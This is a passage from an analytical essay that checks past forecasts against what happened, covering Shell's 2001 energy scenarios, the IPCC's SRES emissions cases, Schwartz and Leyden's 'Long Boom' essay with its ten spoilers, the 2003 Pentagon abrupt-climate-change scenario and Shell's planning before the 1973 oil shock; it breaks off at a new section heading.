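In *Dynamics as Usual*, citizens want clean and secure energy, and governments push for it. Existing technologies improve enough to remain in use. New engines use as little as a third of the fuel, gas replaces coal in power stations, and renewable energy booms with government support until about 2020, then stalls. In *The Spirit of the Coming Age*, change comes from consumers choosing better products. Carmakers sell fuel-cell vehicles that run on a liquid sealed in a box, and vending machines sell twelve litres of it, enough for 400 km. Hydrogen then displaces oil well before oil becomes scarce.

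In *Energy Needs Choices and Possibilities*, Shell analyst Doug McKay wrote that the company wanted the scenarios to inform its choice of technologies and new businesses, and its public position on issues such as climate change. The planners built both scenarios around the question of what kind of energy system would stop the rise in carbon dioxide emissions within fifty years without harming economic growth. Emissions therefore start to fall by 2040 in both, and managers had no scenario in which the world failed to meet that goal.

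The table compares Shell's figures for 2025 with what happened, in exajoules. One exajoule is the energy in about 170 million barrels of oil. The outcomes are rounded, and Shell's counting method differs slightly from the one used in later statistics, so gaps of less than about 5% mean little.

| | 2000 | *Dynamics as Usual*, 2025 | *Spirit of the Coming Age*, 2025 | Outcome, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
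| Oil | 159 | 210 | 233 | about 200 |
| Coal, including gas made from it | 93 | 132 | 156 | about 165 |
| Natural gas | 93 | 167 | 220 | about 150 |
| Nuclear | 29 | 35 | 46 | about 25 |
| Hydroelectricity | 30 | 41 | 49 | about 40 |
| Wind, solar, biofuels and other renewables | 4 | 55 | 45 | about 60 |
| Total | 407 | 640 | 750 | about 640 |

Shell's *Dynamics as Usual* scenario is almost exactly right on total energy use, but trend extrapolation does nearly as well. Energy use grew by 59% between 1975 and 2000, and growth of another 59% gives 647 exajoules. For individual fuels, extrapolation gives 124 exajoules of coal, 216 of oil and 184 of gas, and the scenario is closer to the outcome on all three.

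Even so, the total is right only because the errors cancel. Shell's fuel mix had too much gas, oil and nuclear power and too little coal. Coal releases about 1.7 times as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same energy, so the actual mix released roughly 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in 2025 than Shell's would have.

Most of the coal use that Shell's scenario missed was in China. In *Dynamics as Usual*, moving coal from China's northern regions becomes increasingly costly and difficult, and the country turns to imported gas. China did build gas pipelines and import terminals, but it also opened mines and built railways to serve them. Its coal use rose from about 30 exajoules in 2000 to more than 90 in 2024, one and a half times the increase in Shell's scenario for the whole world. Shell had gas overtaking coal worldwide by 2010, but that year the world used about a third more coal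 than gas.

### Fuel cells, solar panels and shale

In *The Spirit of the Coming Age*, fuel-cell vehicles make up a quarter of worldwide sales by 2025 and half of sales in rich countries. Shell expected the cost of a fuel cell to fall below $50 per kilowatt shortly after 2010, when it would compete with the petrol engine. Toyota began selling its first mass-produced fuel-cell car at the end of 2014, and manufacturers sold only about 13,000 fuel-cell vehicles worldwide in 2024. *Dynamics as Usual* is much closer to what happened. In that scenario, fuel-cell vehicles appear in 2005, but refuelling is inconvenient, consumers are indifferent, and only fleets use them.

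However, about a quarter of the new cars sold in 2025 were plug-in models. Shell had the right share and the right year for a new kind of car, but the wrong technology. Its booklet mentions battery cars only in a table of the choices facing motorists in 1900, which the planners included to show how hard it is to pick winning technologies. They rightly told managers to look for the winner in small markets such as bicycles, computers and mobile phones, and the lithium batteries in today's cars did first spread in phones and laptops. In the same scenario, fear of depending on imported oil pushes China to leapfrog to the new vehicles. That fear did help persuade China's government to support battery cars, which by 2025 made up about half of the country's new car sales, counting plug-in hybrids. Managers would have done well to follow the booklet's general advice, but would have lost money if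 they had invested in boxed fuel.

Shell's planners did well on renewable energy up to 2020 and badly after that. *Dynamics as Usual* correctly has wind and solar power growing by more than 20% a year, and renewables supplying a fifth of electricity in many rich countries by 2020. Growth then stops because villages that accepted a few windmills reject thousands, nobody has found a cheap way to store power, and electricity demand is flat. In the other scenario, people regard renewable energy as "yesterday's technology". The obstacles in *Dynamics as Usual* were real. Planning rules, for example, blocked most new onshore wind farms in England from 2015 to 2024. But global solar output still roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025, because the price of solar panels had fallen by about 90% in the 2010s and batteries became cheap enough to store power for the evening. The planners had imagined that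 a single factory making 200 megawatts of panels a year would bring down costs in 2007. Chinese companies later built factories a hundred times that size.

An older Shell scenario book was more accurate about solar power. According to Jefferson's insider account, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), Shell's planners wrote in January 1977 that solar panels were the most likely non-oil rival to coal and nuclear power. They expected costs to fall steeply but did not expect a major impact before the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

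Neither of Shell's 2001 scenarios includes the American shale boom. Shell knew the gas existed and put "unconventional" gas at 13,000 exajoules, nearly as much as its main estimate of 15,000 for conventional gas. But in its scenarios, rich countries worry about relying on imported gas, and unconventional oil and gas expand in China and India. In the United States, companies learned to drill sideways through shale and crack it with high-pressure water. American gas output roughly doubled between 2005 and 2025, and oil output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million. According to National Geographic, when Shell updated its scenarios in 2011, it counted shale gas among the developments that had shaken the energy world since 2008.

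In Shell's *Dynamics as Usual* scenario, gas largely replaces older American coal-fired power stations after 2010 because fuel subsidies and pollution exemptions for coal end. American coal power did fall by more than half in the following decade, but mainly because shale had made gas so cheap.

### The IPCC's six cases

The IPCC's SRES scenarios are named after its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines and Scenario Families* describes the four stories behind them. A1 is a world of rapid economic growth in which poor countries catch up and population peaks in mid-century. A2 is a divided world with a large population and slower economic growth. B1 has the same population path as A1, but economies shift towards services and clean technology, and countries cooperate globally. B2 relies on local solutions and grows at a moderate pace.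 The four marker scenarios, plus a fossil-intensive and a mostly non-fossil version of A1, make six illustrative cases.

The carbon dioxide figures below are in billions of tonnes of carbon, the IPCC's unit. One tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| | Six illustrative cases | All 40 scenarios | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 2010 | 8.0–9.7 | – | 9.1 |
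| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 2020 | 9.0–12.1 | 7.8–14.7 | 9.5 (10.1 in 2019) |
| World population, 2020 (billions) | 7.5–8.2 | 7.2–8.2 | 7.9 |
| World economy, 2020 (1990 = 1) | 2.0–2.7 | 1.8–2.9 | about 2.2 |
| Primary energy, 2020 (exajoules) | 566–711 | 438–875 | about 585 (605 in 2019) |
| Coal's share of energy, 2020 | 17–29% | 8–42% | about 27% |
| Zero-carbon share of energy, 2020 | 8–21% | 7–26% | about 20% |
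| Sulphur emissions, 2020 (million tonnes) | 60–100 | 48–134 | about 40 |

All the outcomes except sulphur emissions fall inside the narrower range, and sulphur falls outside even the wider one. In the mid-2000s, China began fitting its coal-fired power stations with equipment that removes sulphur, and it cut its sulphur emissions by more than two-thirds in little over a decade. None of the 40 scenarios has the world burning so much coal and releasing so little sulphur. The error matters because sulphur particles reflect sunlight, so cutting sulphur emissions removes some of the cooling that had partly offset the warming from carbon dioxide.

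The world economy grew more slowly than in five of the six scenarios, and this error made their emissions too high. Coal's share of energy was also larger than in five of the six, which had the opposite effect on emissions.

A match on total emissions is also weak evidence that a particular scenario is coming true. B1 and the non-fossil version of A1 both reach 10.0 billion tonnes in 2020. The IPCC's figures for A2 and the fossil-intensive A1 are also close, at 11.0 and 11.2, although the economy is almost 30% larger in the fossil-intensive A1. The IPCC itself noted that different driving forces can lead to similar cumulative emissions.

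### A right total with wrong parts

The B1 marker is the clearest example of errors cancelling. Its projected emissions for the IPCC's four regions add up to 10.0 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020. The world emitted 10.1 billion in 2019, which is the fairest year for comparison because it was the last before the pandemic.

| Billion tonnes of carbon | B1 marker, 2020 | Outcome, 2019 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
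| Western Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and other OECD members of 1990 | 3.2 | 2.9 | +0.3 |
| Former Soviet Union and eastern Europe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rest of Asia, except the Middle East | 3.2 | 4.5 | −1.3 |
| Africa, Latin America and the Middle East | 2.7 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| International ships and aircraft | no separate figure | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| World | 10.0 | 10.1 | −0.1 |

The projected world total is 1% too low, but the absolute regional errors add up to 3.1 billion tonnes, almost a third of actual world emissions.

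Coal accounts for much of this. In the scenario, developing Asia burns 58 exajoules of coal in 2020, whereas China alone burned more than 80. The modellers also projected coal use in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East to rise from 4 exajoules in 2000 to 24 in 2020, but it reached only about 7. They expected the economies of those three regions to triple over the twenty years, but they less than doubled.

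These errors hardly matter to a climate modeller, because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere and warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but they matter a great deal to a mining company or to a diplomat who wants to know whose emissions a treaty must limit.

### Two evaluations and the data since

Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021) made the longest comparison, in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*. They compared four generations of climate scenarios, published from 1990 onwards, with records up to 2017 or 2018. Because the sets start from different values, they compared yearly growth rates for carbon dioxide, population, economic output, total energy and fossil energy.

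Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018, above the range of the 1990 set but well inside the ranges of the later ones. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the scenarios had not systematically overestimated or underestimated global emissions. Their regional results agree with the B1 case. SRES underestimated the growth of emissions outside the rich countries, while emissions in the rich countries grew more slowly than in any SRES case the study examined. They warned that a model can be "right for the wrong reasons". They also found that energy from non-fossil sources grew by 1.7% a year, at the bottom of the SRES range of 1.7% to 3.9%, and that nuclear power fell short of most scenarios.

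Some of the regional error comes from trade. When a factory moves from Ohio to Guangdong, its emissions move too, even if Americans still buy what it makes. The scenarios hardly deal with trade in manufactured goods. Pedersen and colleagues could not tell how much of the error this explains.

The evaluation is not wholly independent, because one co-author, Rob Swart, co-edited SRES and another, Detlef van Vuuren, helped to create the later sets. But the evaluation includes the unfavourable regional results in full, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

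*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess et al., 2021) reached a less favourable verdict. It tested the newer sets, which start in 2005, and found that emissions had grown more slowly than in the scenarios, largely because income per person had also grown more slowly. The two results are compatible because the studies cover different scenarios and periods. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012 and slowly afterwards, so a comparison starting in 2005 omits the first years of the boom and gives more weight to the slow years after it. Earlier criticism also depended on the period examined. In 2003 some critics argued that SRES had emissions growing too fast, while in 2007, during China's boom, others argued that actual emissions were outrunning its most fossil-intensive scenarios.

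Data since 2018 bring the SRES result closer to that of Burgess. Emissions reached a record of about 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025, but they had grown by less than 1% a year since 2013. A straight line between the 2020 and 2030 figures gives 2025 emissions of 9.6 billion tonnes for B2, 10.6 for B1, and at least 11 for each of the other four cases. Five of the six cases were therefore above actual emissions in 2025, compared with one in 2010. China's emissions, the largest source of the earlier underestimate, barely grew in 2024 and 2025.

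The IPCC had told its modellers to assume no new climate policies, but governments did adopt some, including the subsidies that first made solar panels cheap. Actual emissions are therefore only a partial test of the higher scenarios, and it would be too harsh to call them wrong on this evidence. But slower economic growth also kept emissions down, and it had little to do with climate policy.

The simple rules do well here too. Continuing the growth of 1990 to 2000 gives 9.8 billion tonnes in 2025, and continuing that of 1970 to 2000 gives 10.8. Both are closer to the outcome than any of the six cases except B1, which nobody in 2000 could have known to choose.

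### A wide range without probabilities

The SRES writing team broadly agreed that there could be no "best guess" scenario. The IPCC's reasons were that the future is inherently unpredictable and that people will differ about which storyline is more likely. Two members of the team, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, defended the decision in *Nature* in 2001. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a physical event from repeated observations, but that the world's economic development happens only once and depends on what people choose. A wide range of scenarios is also useful in practice. For example, an engineer can test a sea wall design against high and low emissions without first having to predict China's economic growth.

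They were answering the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who had argued in the same journal that if scenarios come without probabilities, readers will supply their own. Officials deciding how much to spend on flood defences will assume some likelihood for each scenario, and they know less about energy than the people who wrote it. Treating every scenario as equally sound also encourages readers to weight them equally, which is itself a judgement about probability.

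Such a wide range is also hard to miss. The 40 scenarios put emissions in 2020 anywhere from 13% to 113% above their 2000 level, so the fact that the actual figure fell within that range is weak evidence of the modellers' foresight. The range could have been wider, but the IPCC had excluded disasters of the kind the Global Business Network described in its 2003 scenario of abrupt climate change. The sulphur result shows that even 40 scenarios can share a mistake.

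The case for giving no probabilities is much stronger for 2100 than for 2020. Annual emissions from fossil fuels in 2100 range from 3.3 to 36.8 billion tonnes across the scenarios, and most of the difference depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody could have put odds on in 2000. Over twenty years, existing power stations, vehicles and populations limit how much emissions can change, so experts could have said that 10 billion tonnes in 2020 was much more likely than 14. Giving rough probabilities for the first two decades and none for the rest would have been honest, and later readers could have checked them against what happened.

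Much as Schneider had feared, many researchers using the next generation of scenarios treated the one with the highest emissions as business as usual, although it required an enormous expansion of coal use. The IPCC did not describe the likelihood of such high emissions as low until its sixth assessment, in 2021, after hundreds of studies had relied on that scenario.

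## The Global Business Network and the Long Boom

"The Long Boom", by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, described a single future and urged readers to believe in it, whereas the IPCC published 40 scenarios and declined to call any likely. Schwartz was chairman of the Global Business Network, the consulting firm he had helped to found after leaving Shell. In *A positive vision for the new planetary civilization*, Satin (1999) called the network a collection of "forward-thinking CEOs and policy analysts". The consultancy Monitor bought the network in 2000, and it disappeared after Deloitte took over Monitor in 2013.

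The network did most of its scenario work for clients, so outsiders can check only a small part of it. Schwartz's two best-known public scenarios describe very different futures. In "The Long Boom", nearly everything goes well until 2020, while in a study he co-wrote for the Pentagon in 2003, Europe's climate has become like Siberia's by that year.

### Fifteen dated claims

David Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* quotes many of the 1997 essay's claims, and Dunn and Open Culture's *In 1997, Wired Magazine Predicts 10 Things That Could Go Wrong* (2021) list others. The claims about world growth, tourism and an internet tax come from the 1999 book, which Satin reviewed.

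| Claim | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| World growth of 4% to 6% a year for twenty years | 3.8% by purchasing power, about 3% at market exchange rates, 1999–2019 | Too high |
| A growing US economy ends the budget deficit by about 2000 | Surpluses from 1998 to 2001, deficits ever since | Right on its date |
| Videophones catch on around 2005 | Skype added video calls in 2006 | Right |
| Intel makes a chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Intel got there in 2005 | Right, and early |
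| Reliable automatic translation by 2020 | Good between major languages, poor for many others | Mostly right |
| Gene therapy for cancer by 2020 | First US approval in 2017, for a type of leukaemia | Partly right |
| Hydrogen-powered cars by 2020 | About 35,000 on the world's roads | Wrong |
| Electric cars bring the end of oil in 2008 | Oil demand kept rising until the pandemic | Wrong |
| People on Mars by 2020 | Nobody had gone beyond low Earth orbit since 1972 | Wrong |
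| Britain adopts the euro in the early 2000s | It never did, and left the EU in 2020 | Wrong |
| Russia has a solid market economy by about 2005, with little risk of reversal | Fast growth, but the state broke up Yukos, the largest private oil company | Half right |
| Growth makes China more democratic | The Communist Party tightened its control | Wrong |
| Government encourages skilled immigration in the 2000s | The US quota for skilled-work visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 after 2003 | Wrong |
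| 1.6 billion international tourist trips a year by 2020 | 1.46 billion in 2019, about 0.4 billion in 2020 | Close until the pandemic |
| A global tax on internet sales raises $300 billion a year for poor countries by 2009 | No such tax; all official aid that year came to about $120 billion | Wrong |

Schwartz and Leyden did best on computers and communications, where they could follow a steady trend. Intel's newest desktop chip in 1997 had 7.5 million transistors. If that number doubled every two years, it would pass a billion in 2011, almost exactly when they predicted. Dunn says the 2007 iPhone fulfilled their videophone prediction, but that phone could not make video calls.

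Schwartz and Leyden's budget claim was bolder. In the summer of 1997, Congress and President Clinton agreed to balance the budget by 2002, and the surplus came in 1998, four years early. But Schwartz and Leyden expected the money to pay for new social programmes and a "spirit of generosity" towards people left behind. Tax cuts, a recession and two wars followed instead, and by 2004 the deficit was above $400 billion.

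The essay's claims about energy are hard to assess because they conflict. In Dunn's summary, electric cars bring about the end of oil in 2008, but Karpf quotes a passage in which fossil fuels have become clean and remain a primary source of power into the middle of the century. Fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in 2019, but they were not clean.

The growth claim matters most because it gives the boom its name. At 5% a year, the middle of the book's range, the world economy would have become 2.7 times larger in twenty years. Measured by purchasing power, it actually became 2.1 times larger. The US economy, which was supposed to lead the boom, grew by about 2.2% a year. Like the intelligence council's growth forecast, the book's forecast looked right until the financial crisis, but world growth averaged about 3.4% from 2012 to 2019.

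According to Satin, Schwartz and his co-authors thought this growth would happen only if the world chose it, and they offered ten guiding principles, such as "Open Up" and "Stay Confident". The growth figure is therefore a conditional claim, but nobody could check whether the world had met a condition such as staying confident.

*The Long Boom* also includes invented documentaries from 2050 looking back on the boom. In one, the big Persian Gulf states lead an "Islamic backlash", waging a high-technology war on Western companies and secular governments in the region. The book correctly anticipated a violent religious movement early in the century, but al-Qaeda was a network rather than a group of states, opposed the Saudi monarchy, and used box cutters rather than high technology. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the book also describes a possible major war over Caspian oil and gas. None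 had broken out by 2020.

### The ten spoilers

The list of spoilers is now better known than the essay. Belshaw, in *WIRED magazine predicts the 21st century... in 1997*, found the list "eerily prescient" but added that the signs may have been visible for some time. Signs of several spoilers were already visible. Russian tycoons had acquired the best state companies cheaply in 1995 and 1996, and in March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan during Chinese missile tests.

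People who share the list tend to remember the opening words of each item, but most items also describe how bad things would have to get. The table paraphrases each item in full and marks it as of the end of 2020.

| Spoiler | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China enter a new cold war, close to a hot one | Tariffs and military rivalry, but about $560 billion of trade in goods in 2020 | Partly |
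| New technologies are a bust and do not raise productivity | US productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1996 to 2004, then by about 1.4% until 2019 | Partly |
| Russia becomes a mafia-run kleptocracy, or a nationalist state that threatens Europe | Putin's associates grew rich on state business, and Russia annexed Crimea | Happened |
| European integration halts, and east and west fail to unite | Eleven formerly communist countries joined the EU and one western country left | Did not happen |
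| An ecological crisis changes the climate and disrupts food supplies, with price rises everywhere and some famines | Food prices jumped in 2008 and 2011, and Somalia had a famine, but there was no lasting global shortage | Partly |
| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Terrorism increased until 2014, but US violent crime fell by more than a third and air travel tripled before the pandemic | Partly |
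| Pollution causes a surge in cancer that overwhelms health services | The US cancer death rate, adjusted for age, fell by more than a quarter | Did not happen |
| Energy prices soar as turmoil in the Middle East cuts oil supplies and alternatives fail | Oil rose from about $20 a barrel to $147 in 2008, mainly because of Asian demand; wind and solar power spread | Partly |
| A plague kills 200 million people or more | COVID-19 killed roughly 15 million in 2020 and 2021 | Partly |
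| A social and cultural backlash stops progress dead | Nationalists won major votes in 2016, but technology and medicine kept advancing | Partly |

Of the ten items on the list, only one happened in full, seven happened in part, and two did not happen. Dunn calls the list "spookily accurate" but leaves out the item on cancer. A professional futurist writing for The Good Men Project counted about half as having happened, "perhaps more". Karpf writes that basically all of them happened, and Leyden agrees.

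The ten spoilers also don't include a financial crash, the event that did most to slow the boom. Watching for all ten would not have led anyone to look at American mortgages in 2007.

### Leyden and Karpf

Leyden reassessed the essay in 2022 in a new one, "The Great Progression", which Karpf quotes at length. He concedes that he and Schwartz were too hopeful about climate change and Mars. He writes that all ten spoilers "did actually appear in some form", and he finds it remarkable that they did not stop "the overarching story". As evidence he cites the spread of the internet from 25 million people to 4 billion, the rise of Apple, China's growth and the Dow Jones index's climb from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000 in 2020.

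Karpf, who assigns the 1997 essay to students every semester, thinks Leyden is rewriting a failed prediction as a success. In his reading, Schwartz and Leyden described a world in which free markets spread everywhere, everyone shares the benefits, breakthroughs keep getting easier and nobody does much harm with them, and that world did not arrive. He also objects that the essay mentions the spoilers only in passing. Schwartz and Leyden did not estimate how likely the dangers were or discuss how to avoid them.

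Some of Leyden's evidence depends on where he starts counting. The Dow rose from about 7,700 when the essay appeared to 30,000, a gain of about 6% a year, which was less than half its rate over the previous seventeen years. Leyden also credits China with lifting 800 million people out of extreme poverty, but that figure is measured from around 1980, and more than a third of them had escaped by the mid-1990s. The essay's subtitle dates the boom from 1980 to 2020, so seventeen of its forty years had already passed when the essay was published.

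The fall in poverty is still the best evidence for Leyden's case. About 1.7 billion people lived in extreme poverty in the mid-1990s and about 700 million in 2019, even though the world's population grew by nearly two billion. Karpf's essay hardly addresses this. The internet also reached more than half of humanity, as Schwartz and Leyden had expected when few people used it.

But the magazine's cover promised 25 years of "prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world". Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, found that each year from 2006 onwards, more countries lost freedom than gained it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1997 and 2019. Deaths in wars involving at least one government fell to roughly 12,000 in 2005, then rose to about 100,000 in 2014, mostly because of the war in Syria. The 25 years ended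 in July 2022, four months after Russia began the largest war in Europe since 1945.

Leyden is therefore right about digital technology and poverty, and Karpf is right about politics and the environment. The spoilers do little to settle the argument, because most of them occurred in a much weaker form than the essay describes. For example, the boom survived a pandemic that killed 15 million people, but this doesn't show that it could have survived the 200 million deaths in the essay's version.

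### Why the forecast is hard to refute

If the boom had stopped, Schwartz and Leyden could have pointed to whichever spoiler had occurred and said they had warned of it. If it continued despite the spoilers, they could say, as Leyden does, that it was stronger than they had thought. Only a failed boom with none of the spoilers would count clearly against them, and that was unlikely with ten broad dangers on the list. As with the council's five brakes on growth, the probabilities multiply. If each danger had an independent one-in-five chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all ten was only about 11%.

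"The Long Boom" could have made its forecast testable by setting a minimum for the boom, such as world growth of at least 4% a year over any ten-year period, and a threshold for each spoiler, with a statement of how much that spoiler would slow growth. The plague spoiler already had a threshold, a number of deaths. With both additions, the decade after 2008 would have shown that the growth forecast had failed.

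Leyden used the same design again in "The Great Progression", which covers 2025 to 2050. In it he promises a "Long Boom Squared" and lists ten new spoilers, including failing democracies, a nuclear explosion and a war with China. Socrates (2026) reports that HarperCollins will publish a book version. One of its claims can already be checked. According to Karpf, Leyden wrote in 2022 that the Reagan-Trump era had ended in 2020 and that progressive politics would inevitably replace it. Trump won the presidency again in 2024.

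### The Pentagon's ice age

In 2003 Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, paid the Global Business Network $100,000 to study the security risks of sudden climate change, according to Monthly Review's *The Pentagon and Climate Change* (2004). The article describes Schwartz as a surprising choice, calling him "the failed prophet" of the long boom.

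*An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) centers on the collapse of a current in the Atlantic. The current carries warm, salty water north, where it releases heat to the air around Europe, becomes denser and sinks, drawing more warm water behind it. Fresh water from rain and melting ice is less dense, and enough of it could keep the surface water from sinking and stop the current. Something similar seems to have happened 8,200 years ago, when Greenland cooled by about 5°F. In the scenario, the world warms until 2010, the current collapses, and the northern hemisphere turns cold, dry and windy.

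| Date | Event in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A storm breaks the Dutch sea defences and makes The Hague unlivable | A storm surge hit that November; the great barrier near Rotterdam closed and held |
| By 2010 | Arctic sea ice is mostly gone in summer | About 4.6 million square kilometres remained, down from about 7 million around 1980 |
| 2010 | The Atlantic current begins to collapse | It weakened by about 30% for a year, then recovered |
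| 2010 | Mass migration towards Burma, with clashes in Bangladesh, India and China | In 2017 more than 700,000 Rohingya fled the other way, from Burma's army |
| 2012 | Cold and drought drive Scandinavians south, and the EU pushes back | No |
| 2015 | European countries skirmish over food and water | No; they quarrelled over refugees, mostly from Syria's war |
| 2018 | Russia joins the EU | The EU had had sanctions on Russia since 2014 |
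| 2018 | The US forms a security alliance with Canada and Mexico | The US put tariffs on their steel |
| 2020 | Northern Europe is up to 6°F colder than in 2010 | Europe had its warmest year on record until then |
| 2020 | Conflicts in the Persian Gulf and Caspian raise oil prices | US crude briefly sold for less than nothing in April |

Schwartz and Randall also imagined France and Germany skirmishing over access to the Rhine in 2022 and a civil war in China in 2025, dates that have now passed. The Rhine did run very low in August 2022, and barges had to carry lighter loads, but nobody fought over it.

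Instruments across the Atlantic recorded a temporary weakening of the current in 2010, just when the scenario had it collapse. Britain also had a temporary cold spell that year, with its coldest December in at least a century. Someone determined to believe the scenario could have seen these events as a match.

### From worst case to prediction

Schwartz and Randall tried to keep readers from taking the scenario as a forecast. On the first page they wrote that it was "not the most likely", and that the scientists they had interviewed thought it extreme. The scientists expected any such change to affect a few regions rather than the whole globe, and perhaps to be much smaller. *Fortune* first reported the story in January 2004 and wrote that the report "doesn't pretend to be a forecast", in a passage that Boing Boing (2004) reproduced.

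A month later the London *Observer* ran the headline "Now the Pentagon tells Bush: climate change will destroy us". The article said defence chiefs had suppressed a secret report predicting that Britain would be "Siberian" in less than twenty years. The report was unclassified, as openDemocracy's *Einstein's gravediggers* pointed out, and *Fortune* had already covered it. Democracy Now!'s *Now The Pentagon Tells Bush* (2004) also called the report secret and treated its scenario as a forecast, writing of a "secret Pentagon report that predicts" disaster.

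The *Observer* took the Siberian climate from the scenario but presented it as something that would happen, not something that could. Marshall, who had ordered the study, then played it down, though even he used the word "predicts". AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004) quotes him telling reporters that "much of what this study predicts is still speculation".

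Randall and Schwartz differed slightly in public about how likely their scenario was. Randall called it "an unlikely event". Schwartz told Borenstein (2004), in *Climate change could cause global woe*, that he "did not write an impossible scenario" and that it could play out within five to fifteen years. He compared it with planning in 1995 for terrorists to crash planes into the World Trade Center. The comparison encourages readers to expect the scenario to happen, because by 2004 they knew that such an attack had taken place.

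The headlines circulated for much longer than the caveats. In December 2019 the blog Fabius Maximus (2019) reprinted the *Observer* story to give readers "perspective" on new warnings of a climate emergency, using an exaggerated warning as an argument for ignoring more careful ones. The geochemist Wallace Broecker, who had done much to draw attention to the Atlantic current, had objected in *Science* in 2004 that such scenarios would only polarise the debate.

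### What a worst case can be marked on

The events after 2010 all depend on the collapse of the current. Because that didn't happen, they are void, and it would be unfair to mark them as wrong forecasts.

For the years before 2010, which precede the collapse, Schwartz and Randall simply made ordinary global warming faster and more destructive. They got the direction right for Arctic ice and the melting of Greenland, but had far too much happen within seven years. The scenario did not need The Hague to flood by 2007, and including the flood gave critics an early and easy target.

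The danger was worth studying, but the scenario's timetable had little support. The cooling 8,200 years ago probably followed the sudden draining of a huge meltwater lake in North America, which released more than 150,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water. No such lake exists now. Greenland has recently been losing about 250 cubic kilometres of water a year, and at that rate it would take some 600 years to release as much. Schwartz and Randall do not mention the lake in their account of the ancient cooling, so readers could not see how much weaker the modern trigger was. In 2001 the IPCC had written that the current could shut down completely "beyond 2100". In 2021 it expected the current to weaken this century, and had only medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly. Some later studies put the risk higher.

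Most of their recommendations would have been sensible even if the current never stopped. They wanted better climate models, measures of which countries were most vulnerable, and rehearsals for mass migration and epidemics. But they also wanted the risk treated as a national security concern while describing it only as "uncertain and quite possibly small". That could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and a Pentagon official needed to know which before deciding whether to spend a million dollars on it or a billion.

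## What the exercises did for the people who used them

When critics list events that scenarios missed, practitioners answer that scenarios are meant to prepare people, not to predict. If scenarios do prepare people, those who worked through them should later have acted sooner, or chosen better, than they otherwise would have. Checking this means finding out what the users did, whether the scenarios led them to do it, and how similar people managed without scenarios. Most published success stories cover only what the users did.

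### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Shell writes in its company history that the 1973 oil crisis shocked the world economy but not Shell. By this account, the company's decision-makers had already imagined a crisis and responded faster than their competitors. Shell says it gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them.

Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, describes the company's planning documents. In the scenario book of January 1973, nine months before the Arab oil embargo, the highest price in any scenario was $6.15 a barrel, in one called *Energy Crisis*. The actual price rose from about $2.50 to $11 within weeks, so that scenario accounted for a little over two-fifths of the increase. It was still much better than a Shell study of January 1971, which treated a price above $2.75 by 1975 as inconceivable.

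The planners gave their clearest warning in May 1973, in a paper written mostly by Guy Jillings. It described a single scenario in which developments in the oil market threatened "the well-being and progress of the industrialised world". Jillings and his colleagues called their assumption extreme but urged governments to give it immediate attention.

Later accounts overstate the success of Shell's scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that one scenario "anticipated the tripling of oil prices". The actual price more than quadrupled, while in the scenario, *Energy Crisis*, it rose about two and a half times. They add that Shell's later scenarios "had far deeper impact", which suggests that the early ones influenced managers less than Shell's history implies. Peter Schwartz wrote in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that Shell rose from one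 of the weaker of the seven big oil companies to one of the two largest, but by sales it was already second only to Exxon in 1970.

Jefferson is not neutral, since he disagreed with Pierre Wack and Ted Newland at the time and calls them "incorrigible optimists". He also recalls that, before joining Shell, he gave its chairman a better guess of $10 to $12. But he takes the prices from dated documents and gives page numbers for many of his other details. Shell does not break down its figure of billions or offer a comparison with what its rivals sold or kept, so nobody outside the company can check it.

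Shell acted on some of its scenarios, with mixed results. In 1971 the planners reasoned that more expensive oil would favour coal and nuclear power. Two years later Shell paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomics, an American company with a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, a former head of planning, later said that the planners' work had "resulted directly" in the company's coal and nuclear investments. The planners were right that oil would become more expensive, but the reactor was a mistake. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build it profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share.

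Jefferson thinks the scenarios helped mainly by leading managers to decide against investments. In 1975 he persuaded the planners of Shell's chemicals business that rising orders came from customers restocking, not from a lasting recovery. In 1981 he used a scenario called *Hard Times*, in which a high oil price eventually falls, to argue successfully against expanding refineries. The oil price collapsed in the winter of 1985–86. These benefits are believable, although Jefferson is reporting on his own advice.

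Shell also says that scenarios helped it anticipate the second oil shock, in 1979. Jefferson says he had suspected since March 1976 that opposition would bring down the Shah of Iran, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. The scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, about seven months before the Shah fled. According to Jefferson, Wack and Newland still took too little notice of the danger. If he is right, a scenario book can include an important event without convincing even the senior people in the department that published it.

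### The Hart-Rudman warning

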